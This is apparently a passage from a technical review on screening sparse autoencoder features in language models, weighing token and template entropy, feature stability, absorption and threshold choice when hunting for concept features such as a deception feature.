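Training a second SAE can help show whether features for single words are just noise from training. Noise would be unlikely to recur, so a researcher could drop those features if they didn't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests which features recur across 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting weights. A feature recurs in another SAE if that SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of features recur in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and the paper calls these stable. About 10% recur in at most 5% of the others, and it calls these unstable.

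Stable and unstable features each include a cluster with low token entropy and another with higher token entropy. From low to higher entropy, the unstable features range from punctuation and formatting to word fragments, and the stable ones range from single words or close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express. Low token entropy therefore does not show that a feature is a quirk of one training run. It also doesn't prove that the feature is a template artifact, because a concept may have only one common word, as meningitis does.

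Recurrence also doesn't rule out an artifact. In the paper, a language model wrote labels for the features, and only labels that predicted the features' activity well were kept. The word "phrase" appears in 32.0% of the labels for stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable ones, while "substring" appears in 11.3% and 38.9%, respectively. The stable examples include features for "so as to" and "no longer". Labels can be wrong, but these percentages suggest that a feature for a recurring phrase such as "hide from" would often reappear after retraining. Keeping only reproducible features would remove many features for word fragments but leave many for template phrases.

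A good label isn't enough to identify a concept feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on copies of those models that have random weights. The random models had learned nothing from text, except that one version kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). A language model labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels, following the method of Paulo and colleagues. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

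Heap and colleagues suspected that the features nevertheless differed in abstractness, which they measured indirectly with token entropy. For each feature, they summed the activations on each vocabulary item in its top examples, then computed the entropy of the items' shares of the total. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this. Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe accurately, which explains how their labels could score so well.

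The experiment also included a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation. Token entropy was high in all layers of this control, although the labels did little better than chance. High token entropy can therefore mean that a feature represents something abstract or that it fires in no recognisable pattern. Ait Hou and Hwa's feature that fires on both senses of 232 words is ambiguous in the same way. Heap and colleagues say that token entropy does not measure abstractness directly. They also computed it only from top examples, which leaves out a feature's weaker activations.

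Because token entropy rises across layers, screening with a fixed cut-off would remove far more features from early layers than from late ones. Comparing a candidate with other features that have a similar firing rate in the same layer avoids this. If the candidate's entropy is well below theirs, that is a reason to read its token list. A candidate deception feature is doubtful if its dominant token is "secretly", whereas one dominated by "lie" may still be only a word feature, but the word at least belongs to the concept.

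### Tokens that a feature promotes

Token composition concerns the text that activates a feature. It is also possible to ask which words the feature makes the model more likely to write, and this takes no prompts at all. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, which turns the final activation into a score for every vocabulary item. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's direction by this matrix, after the model's usual normalisation:

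$$\mathbf{l}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{w}_i)\,\mathbf{W}_U$$

The highest entries of $\mathbf{l}_i$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. Liu and Deng then measure how similar the top ten tokens are in spelling, how similar the model's embeddings of those tokens are, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few tokens, using the entropy of the top 100 scores. They call a feature "semantic" if it does well on all three measures.

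Each threshold is the median of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The absolute pass rates depend heavily on that choice, though the differences between layers are less sensitive to it. In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features pass on average, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none pass in the early layers and over half do in the last. Comparing the encoder weights with the input embeddings instead reverses the pattern in Llama, so that most of the passing features are in the early layers. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing about an early Llama feature from the tokens it promotes, even if it responds to one particular word.

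A template screen can't rely on the label "semantic" alone, because similar spelling counts in a feature's favour. The label is meant to include features that promote "http", "HTTP" and "https". In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "eks". Both pass, with almost equal spelling scores (0.32 and 0.33) and slightly higher embedding similarity for the "ex" feature. A person sees immediately that the first group shares a meaning and the second a string of letters.

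Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as a judge, agreed closely with the classification (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). This supports the claim that the tokens form coherent groups, but not that the tokens in a group share a meaning. The deception candidate's top ten tokens are still worth reading, because "secret", "secretly" and "secrecy" would strengthen the suspicion that it is a word feature, while "pretend", "lie" and "mislead" would weaken it. Liu and Deng also found that removing features with coherent tokens changes the model's score for those tokens, so even a feature for one word can affect its output.

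### Peak tokens across different prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) sorts features by the tokens on which they activate most strongly in several related prompts. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates the computations of a model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing the model's activations. The same method could be applied to SAE features.

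One method starts from a single prompt, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and uses a language model to write several more about its main concepts. For each feature, it records where the feature peaks in every prompt, how many different tokens it peaks on, and how consistent the peaks are. Fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles. A feature can respond to one content word, to a small group of related content words, or diffusely to much of the prompt. In the later layers, it can also peak on function words such as "is" and "the" just before a particular content word, which suggests that it helps the model being studied produce that word.

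A single prompt may not show all the tokens a feature fires on. On the Dallas prompt, one Gemma-2-2B feature fires only on "is", with a value of 3.6. On the other prompts, it also fires on "as" and "the", and its highest value, about 63, is on "the" directly before "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes the word "capital". They say all the peaks come immediately before that word, but one is on "the" in "serving as the seat". "Capital" would have been a natural next word there too, so the feature may fire where "capital" is expected, even if another word follows.

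A token composition table would show all of this feature's firings on template words, so a researcher might take it for a function-word feature and drop it. Before dropping it, it's sensible to record the next content word as well as the preceding ones. Birardi and Paulo search up to seven tokens in either direction.

Their prompts are meant to share the original's prepositions, approximate length and answer position, which makes the peaks easy to compare. This is a weakness for a template screen, which should use prompts from different templates, because a feature that depends on the shared structure would also peak consistently. Interventions on groups of features with the same name support the method as a whole. They redirected the model's answer to a chosen state capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features, but they don't show how often an individual feature has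 the right role.

### Looking for a sufficient surface rule

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether a feature tracks a concept or a surface pattern. For each feature, they take ten contexts from different documents where it is strongly active. The feature passes if at least six contexts share a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, is enough to explain the activity. Whoever judges the contexts does not know which kind of SAE the feature comes from.

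Wang and colleagues used this rubric to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs that encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Both kinds had 65,536 features and the same training text. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features, 34.8% passed for the SAE that reconstructs chunk averages and 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. They also removed the usual cue words from the text and tested whether features could still detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. The chunk SAE detected 66% of the cases, and the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. These rates don't account for false alarms, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the token-level SAEs depended mostly on words like "wait".

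An advantage of the rubric is that the judge must look for a surface explanation. A judge who only has to name a common theme will usually find one, as the annotators in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* did for random directions. However, a phrase and a concept may still occur together in all ten documents. A feature for the phrase "hide from" could pass if all ten sentences happened to be about concealment and the judge overlooked the phrase. The rubric can also reject a feature for a concept that has only one usual word, because that word would be a sufficient surface explanation.

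Features from a chunk SAE also need to be checked for template artifacts. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging a chunk preserves its formatting as well as its meaning, so an SAE can learn features for either. Each feature has only one value for the whole chunk, so there are no firing positions to sort. To find out which words matter, the researcher would have to change the text and encode it again.

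### Artifacts that pass both checks

A high value of either entropy guarantees little, as five constructed features show. All five are equally active in each of the twenty deception templates, and their entropy values are calculated assuming that tokens described as different never repeat.

| What the feature follows | Where it fires | Template entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secretly" | On the word itself | 4.32 | 0 |
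| "secretly" and three synonyms | On the synonym; each occurs in five templates | 4.32 | 2 |
| The start of a prompt | On the first word; five different words each begin four templates | 4.32 | 2.32 |
| Deception | On three words per template, all different | 4.32 | 5.91 |
| "secretly" | On the eight slot tokens after the word, in twenty different facts | 4.32 | 7.32 |

The synonym feature might fire on "secretly", "quietly", "covertly" and "discreetly". It follows a meaning to some extent, but that meaning is secrecy rather than deception, so a sentence about a secretly planned birthday party would also activate it. The token list helps show this, because all the words describe how an action is done and none refers to a false belief. A more general safeguard is to test the feature on deceptive prompts that don't involve secrecy, such as one in which a seller openly praises a defective car.

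Several features that each fire on a single word can also cover a whole category together. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) selected groups of features for nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. Categories with few word forms, such as determiners, generally needed fewer features than open categories such as nouns. They attribute this mainly to the small number of words, which features for individual words can cover without representing the category itself. If deception in a prompt set always involves one of five words, five such features could perfectly separate deceptive from honest prompts.

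Bondielli and colleagues used a control to measure how well a classifier can predict labels from word identity alone. They assigned each word a random part of speech and trained a classifier on the SAE features to predict these labels. It reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real labels. The difference suggests that the features contain more than word identity, but the classifier still learned much of an arbitrary assignment. Researchers could use the same control when testing a whole group of candidates.

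The last feature in the table is the easiest to mistake for a concept feature. It starts firing after "secretly" and continues through the fact that follows, so all its firings are on slot content and its token entropy is higher than that of the deception feature. The same facts appear in the honest prompts, where the feature doesn't fire, so it seems to respond to how the facts are used. But it always starts on the token after "secretly", which the researcher can quickly see by listing the token before the first firing in each prompt. A real deception feature could also start there if "secretly" is the first sign of deception in the sentence, so the researcher then has to change the word and check whether the feature still fires.

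Effects of length and format can be even harder to detect from the tokens. Suppose the deceptive prompts average 30 tokens and the honest ones 22, because the author needed more words to set up a lie. A feature that becomes active after the 25th token will fire mostly on deceptive prompts, in every family and template, on whatever words appear there. The tokens it fires on will roughly match the base rates for the later part of the prompts. To detect such a feature, the researcher can check whether it separates long from short prompts within the deceptive group alone, or lengthen the honest prompts with neutral sentences and see whether it starts firing on them.

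A feature for a format, such as a numbered list, may fire mainly on digits and line breaks, which would be visible in the composition table. But if the feature stays active throughout the list, it will fire on a normal mixture of tokens. Only prompts that combine each format with each concept condition can then show that it tracks the format, as Viliana Devbunova's dataset did for the supposed evaluation features.

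### Features for the first position

Bondielli and colleagues came across position features while testing their groups on simple sentences such as "I see the dog". Many of the sentences began with "I", and some features that fired on "I" seemed to be pronoun features. When they put "1." in front of the sentence, the features fired on the "1" instead. They report the same behaviour in every case they tested but show only one.

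On the original sentences, these features would have had low token entropy and looked like features for the word "I". The composition table would not have shown whether they responded to the word or to its position, because every firing was on an "I" that was also the first word. A researcher can tell these apart by prepending text to some of the prompts and checking whether the feature fires on the new first token instead. Several different prefixes are better than one, since a prefix like "1." also turns the sentence into a list item.

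In many models, a few dimensions of the activation at the beginning of a text can have enormous values, called massive activations. Attention that other positions don't need elsewhere goes there. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that because of these values, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. SAEs with a fixed number of active features tend to reconstruct this direction from several features that are only partly aligned with it, and the combination differs between training runs. Each model has 38 to 106 such features, about 1% of those in use. In one Llama model, 62 of them fire almost exclusively on the start-of-text token.

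If the model always puts the same start-of-text token first, a feature's value on that token is the same for every prompt, because the model has not yet processed anything else. A feature that fires only there cannot separate deceptive from honest prompts, so it will not become a candidate. But a large value on that token can hide differences in how a feature fires on later tokens. If a feature has a value of 300 on the start-of-text token and up to 8 on deceptive sentences, its peak is always 300 and its Cohen's $d$ is 0. The peaks should therefore exclude that position.

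Without a start-of-text token, the first position contains the first word of the prompt, and the danger is greater. Suppose deceptive prompts tend to begin with "You" or "Make" and honest ones with "Tell" or "Explain", and a first-position feature averages 3,010 on the deceptive prompts and 3,000 on the honest ones, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. The means differ by only 0.3%, but Cohen's $d$ is 2.5, compared with 2 for the deception feature in the original forty-prompt example. The template entropy is close to its maximum, and the feature fires on several different words. A crossed design prevents this if the deceptive and honest versions of each template begin with the same word.

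Leaving out the first position does not work for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7%, so the huge values must also occur at other positions. There, the researcher can examine the features' directions. If $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the dominant direction, the alignment of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \cos^2(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{v}_1)$$

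The unstable combinations begin at an alignment of 0.01 in three of the ten models and 0.03 in the others. Below these thresholds, features recur at the normal rate. A few features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every training run, presumably because they represent the dominant direction on their own.

These features can also look important to the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage are missing from a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also studied GPT-2 and found that unstable features have little influence, but it removed random samples of them, so this 1% would hardly affect the result. *Massive Activations* found that most of the damage comes from the parts of the features outside the dominant direction. These parts normally cancel each other out, and removing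 one feature upsets the balance. A large effect on the model's output is therefore poor evidence that such a feature represents a concept.

Alignment with the dominant direction is a warning sign, but it isn't enough reason to reject a feature. When *Massive Activations* added a penalty on the size of the feature values in GPT-2, the number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, and the share of them that recurred in other runs rose from 3% to 72%. In an SAE trained with such a penalty, rejecting every feature with an alignment above 0.01 would discard many reproducible features, some of which might represent concepts.

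## Real but narrow features that the screen discards, and where to set the threshold

A feature for a real concept can have low family, template and token entropy at once, so a screen that removes concentrated features will also remove some real ones. How many real features it removes depends on the concept, the SAE and how much detail the prompts contain.

### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

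Many concepts occur in few contexts. In the four-family deception set, a feature for bluffing would be active only in the card-player family, so its family entropy would be 0. A feature for a concept that belongs to one genre, such as the risk warnings in company reports, would also have an entropy of 0 if only one family contained text of that genre.

Low family entropy is therefore weak evidence against a feature. Low within-family template entropy is stronger evidence, so if a screen uses only one cut-off, it makes sense to apply it to within-family template entropy, provided the feature has fired often enough for that entropy to be reliable.

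Narrow features also become more common as SAEs grow. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They report that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE apparently must be to have a feature for it. A cut-off that discards few real features from a small SAE may therefore discard many from a large one, which is what a researcher looking for a rare concept would choose.

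Some very rare features may be excluded as dead before the screen is applied. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. They expect that better training could reduce these numbers, so most dead features are probably wasted capacity. But a feature for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens has a 61% chance of not firing in such a sample and being counted as dead.

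### Concepts with one usual wording

Some concepts nearly always appear in the same words. A contract clause that shifts liability usually contains "indemnify and hold harmless", and Python code that handles an error contains "try" and "except". A feature for either concept would fire in few templates and on few tokens, and even its within-family entropy would be low. Peng and colleagues list an SAE feature for the saying "Everything's bigger in Texas", where the wording is part of the concept.

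Such features look just like template artifacts, which raises the question of whether single-word features matter to a model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by removing such features in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three families of SAEs: GemmaScope (grouped with a similar set for GPT-2), LlamaScope and BatchTopK.

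For the removal experiment, Cho and colleagues looked for features whose direction resembles the embedding of one token much more than that of any other. They then ran each model on 4,096 web texts of 128 tokens. Wherever such a feature fired, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and measured how the model's output score for the feature's token $t$ changed:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - f_i\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \Delta_i = z_{\mathrm{ablated}}(t) - z_{\mathrm{clean}}(t)$$

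They averaged $\Delta_i$ over the positions where the feature fired. For comparison, they removed random features from the same SAE that had similar average values but were not single-token features.

Cho and colleagues ran 208 statistical tests, one for each layer of seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing the single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the random ones. Removing features from late layers had a larger direct effect on the output, while removing them from early layers disrupted the layers that followed more.

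A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. For Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, the median change was −0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.37, which lowers them by about 31%. Across the models, removing a feature for a number changed the score by −0.52 on average, compared with −0.06 for content nouns, the largest group.

The selection method may explain part of the effect, since subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower that token's score whatever the feature does. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing the single-token features with the other features most similar to them in alignment. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine comparisons, but close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the comparison features lowered the score by 1.3 on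 average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features, so alignment could account for much of the effect there.

The experiment makes it unlikely that word features are noise, but it does not show that they represent concepts. A feature for "secretly" would probably pass the test, but it would still be a template artifact if someone had labeled it "deception". The results are a reason to keep word features in an account of how a model works, as long as they are labeled as word features.

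A cut-off may also not carry over from one SAE to another. Cho and colleagues first identified single-token features by their activity. Among the 20 tokens that activate a feature most, the second-highest value had to be at least 30% below the highest, at least 60% of the tokens had to be forms of the same word, and the top token had to be a complete word. This rule found almost no features in the LlamaScope SAEs, whereas comparing directions found 2,872. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion after training that changed the distribution of the features' values. An entropy threshold also depends on those values, so it needs recalibrating for each SAE.

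Removing a feature also had different effects in the two SAE families. Cho and colleagues estimated the token's rank among all possible next tokens directly from the layer's activations. After removal, the rank stayed within twice its previous value for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, which suggests that other features carry the same information. For GemmaScope, the figure was 62% to 71% in the Gemma 2 models but 91% in Gemma-3-1B. The study's summary describes this as a difference between SAEs on the same base model, but no model in the study had both LlamaScope and GemmaScope SAEs, so the difference could come from the models instead.

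Comparisons within a model are more reliable. In 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features for the same token, removing the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than removing the GemmaScope one, although the share of tokens that kept their rank was about the same. The activation function does not seem to explain this, because when Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width with different activation functions, the type that resembles GemmaScope had the larger effect. They suspect that other parts of the training recipe are responsible.

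In 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, such as "createElement", removing a feature affected a similar number of later layers in GemmaScope and BatchTopK, compared with 29% for function words. The code and mathematics pairs involve only 44 different tokens, but features for code syntax, which a token check would flag, seem to be among the most consistent across SAEs.

### Features that split

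SAE training can also make a broad concept look narrow. An SAE with more features may split a mathematics feature into separate ones for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L".

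To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the $k$ most useful features for a letter and checked whether allowing one more feature raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

If a deception feature split into four, one for each family of the deception set, each part would have a family entropy of 0, but their summed activity would have 2 bits. A researcher can therefore look for candidates that improve a classifier together, sum their activity and recompute the entropies. Four phrase features, one from each family, would also sum to 2 bits of family entropy, so the within-family entropy of the sum has to be high as well.

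This calculation cannot recover every split feature. The two features for "L" respond to different forms of text, and a concept could similarly split into one feature for each common way of expressing it. Each feature would then respond to particular wordings, and only the group as a whole would respond to the meaning.

### Features that fall silent where a more specific one fires

Chanin and colleagues also describe absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific feature takes over its role. The word "short" starts with S, so an ideal SAE would represent it with a feature for "short" and a feature for "starts with S". Suppose the two directions, $\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{short}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_S$, are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation on the word is their sum. The sparsity charge for two separate features, each with a value of 1, is

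$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

A single feature with the direction $\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{short}}+\mathbf{d}_S$ rebuilds the activation equally well, and its charge is only

$$\lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{short}}+\mathbf{d}_S\rVert_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction and an S feature that does not activate on "short". Training also favours absorption in an SAE that limits the number of active features, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

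Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with another, more general feature, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and otherwise looks like a feature for that one word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But its value on "short" is about five times as high, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 does. Removing feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct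 letter, but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly has the largest effect. We don't know how often absorption affects concepts such as deception, because the tests used spelling, which is unusual in that every word has exactly one first letter.

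A general deception feature could lose entropy in this way. If a bluffing feature absorbed it in the card-player family, the general feature would be active in only three families, and its family entropy would fall from 2 bits to 1.58. If similar features replaced it in two more families, its entropy would fall to 0.

The screen could also discard the absorbing feature. A feature that fires only on "bluff" but includes the deception direction would look like a word feature in a token check. Discarding it would especially harm a deception monitor, because the general deception feature doesn't fire where the "bluff" feature does.

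### Prompts that add detail

A feature can also fall silent when a prompt becomes more specific. Bolik, Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, built 200 sequences of prompts that start with a plain noun, as in "This is a shovel", and add up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the features for "shovel" to stay active. If $F(t_0)$ is the set of features active on the noun in the plain prompt and $F(t_k)$ the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share that is lost is

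$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0)\setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

It was typically between 20% and 60% and rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Absorption doesn't fully explain the losses, which were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, a type designed to reduce absorption. In SAEs with a fixed number of active features, some loss is unavoidable because the adjectives' features must take some of those places. Bolik and colleagues also applied each SAE to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle of the main model they examined, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. For most of these features, the encoder's result on the noun was now close to zero, so the signal had faded rather than being suppressed by a strong opposing signal.

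Some of the loss is expected, because adding an adjective changes the word before the noun, and a feature for nouns directly after "a" should then stop firing. Automatic labels also fit the lost features slightly less well than the ones that remained, so clear concept features may be somewhat more robust than the average feature.

How much this harms an entropy screen depends on the templates. Suppose ten of twenty templates are short and ten are detailed, and a deception feature does not fire in four of the detailed ones. It still fires in 16 templates, so its template entropy is at most 4 bits instead of 4.32, and any sensible cut-off would keep it. But a rule that requires firing on 90% of the prompts would discard it. Entropy becomes misleading when a feature fires only on short prompts and the set contains few of them. If only two of the twenty templates are short, such a feature has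 at most 1 bit and looks like an artifact. Including several levels of detail in every template family makes this less likely. A researcher can also sort the templates by length to see whether the feature's activity falls as the prompts become more detailed.

### A precedent at the other extreme

Researchers have previously mistrusted SAE features because of unusual activity. SAEs are meant to produce features that fire rarely, but some features fire on more than 10% of all tokens. These dense features are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and it was unclear whether they were by-products of training. Some researchers had already proposed changing the training loss to remove them.

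Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are a by-product of training, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. A by-product of training should have appeared in both cases, so the dense features evidently depend on something in the activations.

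Sun and colleagues then identified six kinds of dense feature. Some track position in a sentence, paragraph or text, and others seem to follow the current topic. Some affect how certain the model is about the next token, and some promote tokens that start with a particular letter. Others respond to content words such as nouns and verbs, and the last kind reconstructs the direction along which activations vary most. These categories cover fewer than half of the dense features, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that the rest are meaningful.

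The study shows that odd statistics alone are a poor reason to call a feature noise. It gives less support for keeping such features on a list of concept candidates, because a feature that tracks distance from the last full stop is real but is not a deception feature. The screen should therefore record what a rejected feature seems to track instead of marking it as meaningless.

### Two cuts on a thousand candidates

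As a hypothetical example, suppose contrastive selection produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are template artifacts, 560 are broad concept features and 140 are narrow ones. A strict threshold removes 270 artifacts, but also 98 narrow features and 11 broad ones. A lenient threshold removes 180 artifacts, 35 narrow features and 3 broad ones.

Precision is the share of kept features that are real concept features. Recall is the share of real concept features that the screen keeps.

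| | No screen | Lenient cut | Strict cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts kept | 300 | 120 | 30 |
| Broad concept features kept | 560 | 557 | 549 |
| Narrow concept features kept | 140 | 105 | 42 |
| All features kept | 1,000 | 782 | 621 |
| Precision | 70% | 84.7% | 95.2% |
| Recall | 100% | 94.6% | 84.4% |
| Recall, narrow features only | 100% | 75% | 30% |
| Precision, leaving out broad features | 32% | 47% | 58% |

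The strict cut keeps only 30% of the narrow concept features, compared with 75% for the lenient cut. Overall recall remains high despite this loss because four in five concept features are broad, and nearly all of those survive. The broad features also raise overall precision. Without them, 42 of the 72 features that pass the strict cut are real, or 58%.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not settle the choice either. It is 0.895 for the strict cut and 0.893 for the lenient one. What matters is how costly each error is. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a missed artifact and $c_d$ the cost of a false discard. The strict cut is better if

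$$30c_m + 109c_d < 120c_m + 38c_d$$

which simplifies to $c_m > 0.79\,c_d$. If a missed artifact is three times as costly as a false discard, the strict cut has half the total cost of the lenient one. If a false discard is three times as costly, the lenient cut is about a third cheaper.

The result also depends on how common artifacts are. If the same 700 concept features came with only 100 artifacts, and the strict cut again removed 90% of the artifacts, it would discard 90 artifacts and 109 concept features, so more than half of its discards would be mistakes. A crossed prompt set written by several authors should produce fewer artifacts, so the threshold should be more lenient when the prompts are better.

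### Choosing a cut for the purpose

A strict threshold is appropriate when people will rely on a feature's label without much further testing, for example when the feature can trigger an alarm in a deception monitor. Such a monitor also needs a probe trained on labelled examples, because the strict threshold discards 70% of the narrow features and could make the monitor miss several unusual kinds of deception.

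A lenient threshold suits searching for concepts that nobody has specified, which Peng and colleagues consider the best use of SAEs. In such tasks the concept is the output, as when a researcher asks which concepts predict how much attention a headline gets. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are also getting increasingly good results when the concept is the input, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs, so the advantage of simpler methods may shrink.

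If Peng and colleagues are right, a strict cut interferes with what SAEs do best. Researchers are most likely to think of broad concepts without help, but a narrow feature may be the only hint that a concept matters. Missed artifacts also do less harm in a search for new concepts, provided the researcher tests each finding on new data before believing it. They still waste time, since about one candidate in seven is an artifact after the lenient cut.

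### Ranking and flagging instead of deleting

A researcher can use both thresholds instead of choosing one. Together they divide the candidates into 621 that pass both, 218 that fail both and 161 that pass only the lenient one. This last group contains 90 artifacts, 63 narrow features and 8 broad ones, so entropy is weak evidence of whether any one of them is real, and further tests are most valuable there.

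If the tests classify 90% of these 161 features correctly, they would return about 64 concept features and 9 artifacts to the list, bringing its precision and recall to 94% each. Precision would be nearly as high as with the strict cut, and recall nearly as high as with the lenient one, after testing 161 features instead of 1,000.

The 218 features that fail both cuts include 35 narrow ones, so they are worth storing rather than deleting, along with each feature's entropies, firing count and most common tokens. These records help determine the follow-up. A feature with low family entropy but high within-family entropy needs prompts from more scenarios, while one with low within-family entropy needs new wordings. A feature that has hardly fired needs more data first.

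When there is time to test only some of the candidates, a ranking is more useful than a yes-or-no decision. But ranking by entropy alone would always put narrow features near the bottom. Reserving some tests for a random sample of low-ranked features gives these features a chance of being tested, and helps estimate how often the screen is wrong.

### Measuring the screen's errors

Nobody knows how many of the discarded features were real. In the single-token study, Cho and colleagues tightened their activity rule for GPT-2, and the share of features whose automatic label contained the expected word rose from 64% to 81%. But the number of features fell from 364 to 148, so the number with a matching label fell from about 233 to 120. It is uncertain whether the lost features were real single-token features, and the researchers could rate the precision and recall of their thresholds only in words,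 such as "high" and "low".

Hand labels can provide an estimate, but labelling 100 random features from all 1,000 candidates would be inefficient because only about 14 would be narrow. Sampling the kept and discarded features separately would be better. In a sample of 100 of the 379 features that the strict cut discards, about 29 would be real, and the estimated share of real features would usually be within 8 percentage points of the true share. A sample of 100 kept features would contain only about five artifacts, so measuring missed artifacts accurately takes more labels.

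Labelers should not know a feature's entropy or whether the screen kept it. They should give more weight to how the feature responds to new prompts that separate the concept from its usual wording than to its top examples. Two people should label some of the same features, because frequent disagreement would make the estimated error rates unreliable.

Synthetic data avoids the labelling problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction. The features fire at different rates, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features that fire, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus a constant vector. *SynthSAEBench* then trains an SAE on these activations,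 matches each SAE feature to the known feature with the most similar direction, and counts how often the two fire together.

The same approach could measure the errors of a template screen, but the benchmark has no prompts, so a researcher would need to add artificial ones. Some known features could stand for templates and others for concepts. Each prompt would contain one template feature, and each concept feature would occur in either many families or only one. After contrastive selection and screening, the matches would show which discarded features were concepts and which kept features were templates. Repeating this at many thresholds would give full precision and recall curves, with separate results for narrow features.

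*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this synthetic data to check scores that researchers use to compare SAEs. One of them, spurious correlation removal, is based on the SHIFT method and measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after removing the features most associated with a misleading cue. When many features were removed, SAEs that had recovered the known features less well scored higher. With 500 features removed, the score also fell during training on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. A score that sounds reasonable can therefore rank SAEs in the wrong order, so template entropy deserves the same kind of check.

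Chanin also included a perfect SAE, whose features have exactly the right directions and values. Running a template screen on such an SAE would show which errors come from the screen and the prompts alone. Any additional errors on a trained SAE would come from splitting, absorption and other training faults.

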